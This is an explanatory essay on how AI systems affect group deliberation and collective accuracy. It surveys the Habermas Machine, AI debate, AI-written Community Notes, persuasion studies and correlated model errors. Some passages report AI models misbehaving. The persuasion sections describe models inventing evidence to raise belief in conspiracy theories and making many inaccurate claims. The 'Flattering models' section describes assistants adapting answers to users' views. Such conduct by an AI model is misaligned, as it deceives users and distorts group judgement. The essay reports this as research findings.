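In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, each member of a group writes a short opinion in private, and the system turns these opinions into a statement for the whole group. Members never talk to each other. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, mostly with groups of about five people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

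The system does this by simulating an election. One language model drafts many candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on that member's written opinion, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes. Suppose two members want to lower the voting age for all elections, one wants to start with local elections, and two want no change. If starting locally is everyone else's second choice, that statement beats each of the others three votes to two, although only one member ranks it first.

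Members then rank some of the drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

The researchers compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, who were not professionals. They asked one member of each group to write a statement too, and offered a bonus each time the other members preferred it. The other members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time.

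Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. It didn't rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Views also converged when people preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

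The system gave weight to minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Its opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

All these results measure agreement or people's ratings of the statements, and the design could even make a group's conclusions less accurate. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla each write to the Habermas Machine about their machine part, and each mentions the one fact they know. The first model could combine the facts and draft a statement that the part will be late. But all three also wrote that the part will probably arrive on Friday, and the second model uses what they wrote to predict which statements they would endorse, so the correct statement could lose the simulated election to a false one. A more capable model might combine the facts more reliably, but choosing statements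 by predicted approval would still favour what people already believe.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding an AI assistant that gives members reliable information, much as expert witnesses do in citizens' assemblies.

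Another objection is that consensus may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that steering people towards consensus may conflict with their freedom to reason for themselves, and that Habermas did not propose such steering. The Habermas Machine's developers reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. Agreement may also be the more useful goal for questions like the voting age, which depend largely on values.

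### Preparing people to disagree

A chatbot can also prepare people for a discussion without joining it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to a chatbot running on Google's Gemma 4 model, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot took no side and asked people what they thought, knew and were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason.

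The researchers measured discussion quality with an index of how well people justified their views, respected counterarguments and sought common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. Answering written questions had no detectable effect on discussion quality, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did.

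The chatbot's benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the gain was 0.38 standard deviations. The experiment detected no gain in groups whose members started on the same side, but there were only 88 such groups, so it could have missed a small gain.

Gemma 4 also scored the discussions, so the index may favour the style of reasoning that the chatbot encouraged. Another model and human checks of 108 messages broadly supported the scores. But the index gives credit for offering reasons, whether or not they are true. People changed their minds by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, but those who used the chatbot did more of it before the discussion.

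Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, also measured the quality of conversation. In two-person chats about a divisive political topic, an AI suggested ways for one person to reword their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their own policy positions did not change.

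### Hearing two AI systems argue

To measure accuracy, Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false answers to questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Human judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic, chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

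| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a single AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people read a debate, then vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Several people read a debate, then vote with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single advocate argued for the false answer as often as for the true one, so persuasiveness alone could not improve accuracy. If people accept the advocate's answer 70% of the time, whether it is true or false, they are right 70% of the time when it is true and 30% when it is false, an average of 50%. In a debate, two equally skilled advocates argue for opposite answers, so their skill should roughly cancel out. That leaves any advantage the truth has, for instance because one debater can expose a contradiction in the other's story. A single adviser that tried to give the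 right answer would be much harder for a debate to beat.

The gain for individual judges is less impressive than it looks, because people who were right 41.3% of the time could have reached 50% by ignoring their beliefs and guessing at random. The gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance, since fewer than 100 people judged under each of the first two arrangements.

Voting did better, and confident judges' votes were more reliable. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from individual answers. When people who had read a debate discussed it with each other, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

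AI judges that were weaker than the debaters gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change when they started with their own beliefs. Several had been right more than 80% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people.

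In a study by Carro and colleagues, discussion made panels of AI judges more accurate only when the judges were different models. Some judges in each panel were given false beliefs at the start. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, as judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of seven judges that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion.

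### Notes that opponents both find helpful

People can also judge what an AI system writes by rating it independently. On the social network X, volunteers propose short "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) explain that the algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and that these viewpoints closely match left and right in politics. In simplified form, it assumes that

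rating = rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and finds the values that best fit everyone's ratings. If a note appeals mainly to one side, the formula attributes its support there to slant rather than helpfulness.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first gets approval from 95% of the left and 15% of the right, and the second from 75% of each. A simple count favours the first note, by 79% to 75%. But the algorithm scores the second higher, because a rater midway between the two sides would be expected to approve of it 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the first. The algorithm also pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings, so a handful of enthusiasts cannot easily get it shown.

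Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents are less likely to make the same mistake. Both sides can still be wrong, and a true note that one side dislikes may never appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. That study came out before AI systems could write notes.

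Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but only people can rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all found the AI notes more helpful on average, by about 10 percentage points among centrists. Only 13% of the AI notes qualified to be shown, compared with 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. These figures measure how helpful raters found the notes, not how accurate the notes were.

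Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that one AI writer run by their team produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. On 42% of the posts that had a helpful note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were satisfied with the AI's note. But the AI often wrote its note first, so some volunteers may not have written notes they otherwise would have.

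The team trains its AI writer on what people have found helpful. The AI writer may therefore learn to write accurate notes, or notes that only seem accurate to both sides, and ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

### Persuasion with and without the truth

A single AI advocate can change opinions considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, usually one instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured changes in political attitudes and the accuracy of the models' claims. Simply telling a model to be persuasive shifted attitudes by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy tested. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

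Models that gave more information also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A listener would hear nine or ten inaccurate claims in one conversation, too many to check during it.

The number of claims mattered more for persuasion than their inaccuracy. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have helped, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims also predicted how persuasive human experts were.

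The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such conversations reduce belief even when people think they are talking to a human.

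In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a drop in belief generally meant a gain in accuracy. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
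|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the effect of its misleading arguments by almost two-thirds, partly because it sometimes refused to make them or ended up arguing the other side. Some of the effect remained, since a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out their context. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims from the misleading one left people about 6 points less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start.

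Greater ability did not make models more honest. When the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Models released since then may behave differently.

### What decides which effect a group gets

The effect of a persuasive AI depends first on how often it argues for the truth. Assuming all the theories are false, the figures for standard GPT-4o imply that it would make beliefs more accurate on average if it argued for the true side more than 48% of the time. Instructing it to use only accurate claims lowers that threshold to 29%. A company or government's choice of what the AI argues for can therefore matter more than the model's skill.

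The effect of an AI system on a discussion also depends on whether anyone makes the opposing case. Hackenburg and Costello tested conversations between one person and one AI, with nobody else there to object. In a group, a member who knows better can challenge a false claim, but only if they hear it and speak up. If an AI system separately persuades each member of the same false claim before they meet, they may already agree when they arrive and have little reason to question it.

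The last influence is how the group turns what it has heard into a belief. A system that selects for approval can work well when the group needs a compromise, but a factual question also requires a separate check on the truth. Before relying on a Friday delivery, Asha, Ben and Carla could ask one AI system to argue that the part will arrive and another to argue that it won't. Each person could then write down a probability before the group talks. They would still have to tell the systems about the closed plant and the empty warehouse, because without those facts the system arguing for a Friday delivery might make the more persuasive case.

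## What happens when everyone consults the same AI models?

When every member of a group consults the same AI model before meeting, each member's answer can improve while the group's answer gets worse. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 98% of the time. If they all copy a model that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90% because everyone is wrong whenever the model is wrong.

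### Ten managers and one model

Most people would combine the model's answer with their own view. Suppose ten managers make unbiased estimates of next month's sales, and their errors are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 20. Each manager's error variance is 400, and the error variance of their average is 40. A model's errors have a standard deviation of 10, so its error variance is 100. Before the meeting, each manager privately asks the model and gives its estimate 80% of the weight, which is the best weight for someone working alone. Each manager's error variance drops to 0.2² × 400 + 0.8² × 100 = 80.

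But 64 of that 80 comes from the model's error, which all ten managers now share, so their errors correlate at 64/80 = 0.8. The ten managers then count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent ones, and the variance of their average rises from 40 to 66.

The table gives the error variance for groups of different sizes. In the last column, the managers make their estimates without the model, and the group then combines their average with the model's estimate, using the best weight.

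| Managers | Nobody uses the model | Everyone asks the model first | The group adds the model's estimate once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 133 | 69 | 57 |
| 6 | 67 | 67 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 66 | 29 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 64 | 3.8 |

Consulting the model privately helps a group of three but harms any group larger than six. Each manager in a large group should rely on the model much less than they would when deciding alone, but they can't tell how much less unless they know whether their colleagues have also consulted it.

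### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other firm's evaluator, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

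Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for an evaluator and by 0.46 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
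|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 61.8, compared with 62.1 if both use their own evaluators. The firm that chooses second must take the next name on the same list, which may contain a mistake, whereas its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh.

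Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is still better on average than the second name on the same list.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Under the first condition, the second firm prefers an independent ranking to a shared one when the two are equally accurate. It would still share a nearly perfect algorithm. At some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between using it too and using its own evaluator. Under the second condition, two firms using their own evaluators would do better at that point than two firms sharing the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms adopt it and end up worse off than if each had used its own evaluator.

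The theorem shows only that this can happen for some algorithms, and the loss may be small. In the example, it is about 0.5%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm makes its own best choice, the firms' hires are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. This assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that assumption, there is no limit on the loss.

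### How alike are AI models?

People could avoid a monoculture by using different models if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

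Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement among models is justified, since accurate evaluators should all reject an unsuitable applicant. But applicants whom the models misjudge have few other chances of an interview.

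Shared mistakes limit the accuracy of a vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17.

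*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent judges. The paper compares this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But any two forecasters' errors are partly correlated because they are measured against the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The comparison is therefore fair only if the figures for people also include this effect.

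Asking one model many times helps even less than asking different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 fairly small models. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent judges, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

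### Similar ideas

Different models can also give similar responses when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the responses using numerical representations of their meaning, with identical ones scoring 1. A single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to advertise phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

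These scores look less striking with a better comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that responses to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. They found that 20–32% of pairs with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

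Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found that "time" was one of the least varied of 12 topics, with 80.5% of the metaphors comparing time to a river. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of responses, so users can get more varied responses without waiting for new models.

Neither study compared the models with people, who might also write a lot about rivers. A 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, made this comparison on creative tasks. It found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's responses did.

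### Panels of different models

Some differences between models are large enough to be useful. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues formed panels of three small models from different makers: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model answered alone, and then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. The researchers also tested panels of three copies of one model.

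| Task | Panel's consensus compared with the average of its first answers | Consensus of three copies | Most accurate model without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of disks in a jar (14 photographs) | More accurate | No improvement | Gemini, which beat the mixed panels |
| Rating 100 machine-learning papers | More accurate | No improvement | Claude, which beat the mixed panels |
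| Forecasting 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup | More accurate | Not tested | Gemini, which beat the mixed panels |

On the jar task, discussion reduced the mixed panels' typical error from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Showing the models each other's numbers without discussion helped less. In the paper-rating task, "accurate" means matching the decisions of human reviewers, who make mistakes too. Even without recent news, the football panels did about as well as prices on the prediction market Polymarket, but 44 results are too few to rule out a modest difference.

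Copies of a model can correct few of each other's mistakes because they tend to make the same ones. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, three rounds of debate between copies reduced the differences between their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Telling copies to reason in different ways does not reliably fix this either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that this method failed in a mathematics competition.

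Someone who already knows which model is best for a task should usually use that model alone, since the best model on each of the three tasks beat the mixed panels. But the model that did best on the jar and football tasks did worst of the three on the paper ratings, so a group with no record of how the models perform on its task is safer using a mixed panel.

A model can also be valuable to a panel without being its best member. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 questions from a 2025 tournament. The best team used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Teams were scored on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

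Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it worsened the team's score by 1.7 points, more than removing any other member. Removing either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 worsened the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the team using the same questions on which they scored it, and they give no margins of error, so the exact figures are uncertain.

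Two other studies point the same way:

- Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a statistical method to combine forecasts from 15 models. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost none with its accuracy. With only 15 models, that could be due to chance. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.
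- Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups. In 11 groups, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the best single model when combined with learned weights. But the researchers identified these pairs afterwards, and only 28% of all the pairs they tried succeeded.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that advice from three or five AI systems usually improved people's decisions, but not significantly when five systems were split almost evenly. Such a split still shows people that the question is hard, which they might not learn from a single system.

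### Do people become more alike?

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that ChatGPT reduces the variety of people's ideas in brainstorming. Less variety can hurt a group even if each idea gets better. Suppose ten people each have an unrelated idea with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If an AI system doubles each idea's chance to 20% but leads all ten people to the same idea, the group's chance falls to 20%.

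Evidence from forecasting is much weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined 179 questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts later moved towards what language models would have predicted, but this shift was explained by the forecasts also moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence from language models as small as the one it estimated. It also took its second reading of the forecasts from February 2023 onwards, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, so it may reveal little about forecasters today.

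### Flattering models

A model can mislead a whole group without giving everyone the same answer. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that five leading AI assistants tended to adapt their answers to users' stated opinions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

Suppose Asha and Ben both start from even odds that a delivery will arrive on time. Asha's evidence moves her to 70%, and Ben's moves him to 30%. Each tells the same flattering model their view, and it agrees with both. If they treat its agreement as independent evidence, as strong as their own, Asha moves to 84% and Ben to 16%. Their average is still 50%, but the gap has grown from 40 points to 69. Their average Brier score worsens from 0.29 to 0.37, whether or not the delivery arrives on time.

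Flattery does more damage when everyone on a team leans the same way. Each member can truthfully report that the AI agreed with them, and the others may count these reports as independent confirmations. This example is hypothetical, and the evidence that models flatter individual users doesn't show how often flattery makes groups less accurate. A user can test for flattery by asking the question again in a new conversation while claiming to hold the opposite view. If the model agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either view.

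### Knowledge collapse

AI systems could also weaken a group by reducing how much new evidence its members gather. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar published a mathematical model of this effect in 2026 and called it *knowledge collapse*. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) sets out the model's main assumptions:

- People need both general knowledge, which a society builds up slowly, and knowledge of their own situation, and each makes the other more useful.
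- When people work something out for themselves, they mostly help themselves but also add a little to general knowledge.
- AI supplies the knowledge that people need for their own situation without adding to general knowledge.
- People make much less effort when AI makes effort less necessary.

Under these assumptions, a society can end up with permanently low general knowledge, and more accurate AI does not always leave people better off.

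A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 mechanics each add one newly discovered fault to a shared database every year, and a tenth of the entries go out of date each year. The database settles at 1,000 current entries. Then an AI system that uses the database gives such good answers that 80 mechanics stop investigating faults themselves. With only 20 new entries a year, the database shrinks towards 200. After ten years it still has about 480, so the decline may be too slow for anyone to notice at first. As in an information cascade, each mechanic who stops investigating makes a sensible choice, but the group loses the evidence they would have added.

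*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that nobody has measured how much AI reduces people's effort, although the model's conclusion depends on this figure. If the mechanics started investigating again as soon as the answers got worse, the database would recover. The paper also objects that the model may be wrong to assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. The AI system could ask mechanics which repairs worked and record the results, and the database might then grow faster than before. The paper adds that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Knowledge collapse is therefore a possible outcome in a model, whereas researchers have directly measured the loss of variety in brainstorming.

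### When a common source helps

A common source can also correct a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the ten managers all tend to overestimate sales by 15. Averaging can't remove this bias, so their average has an expected squared error of 15² + 40 = 265. If each gives 80% of the weight to an unbiased model, the bias shrinks to 3 and the expected squared error falls to 9 + 66 = 75, even though the managers' errors are still highly correlated.

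This works only if the model doesn't share its users' bias. Language models learn from what people write, so they may repeat common mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that models tended to overestimate probabilities on largely the same topics as people had before ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five topics, so this is weak evidence.

Experiments with trainees show that AI can make people more accurate without making their mistakes more alike. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans, in two experiments at a Chinese hospital. The AI predicted cancer from the scans and was not a language model. In the first experiment, novices who had its help during training later made more accurate diagnoses, whether or not they had AI help at the time. But they shared more errors than novices who had its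 help only while diagnosing.

In the second experiment, novices who used the AI on earlier cases did better on later cases without it and shared fewer errors. A hospital that combines several doctors' readings might therefore do better to let trainees learn to read scans themselves before giving them the AI.
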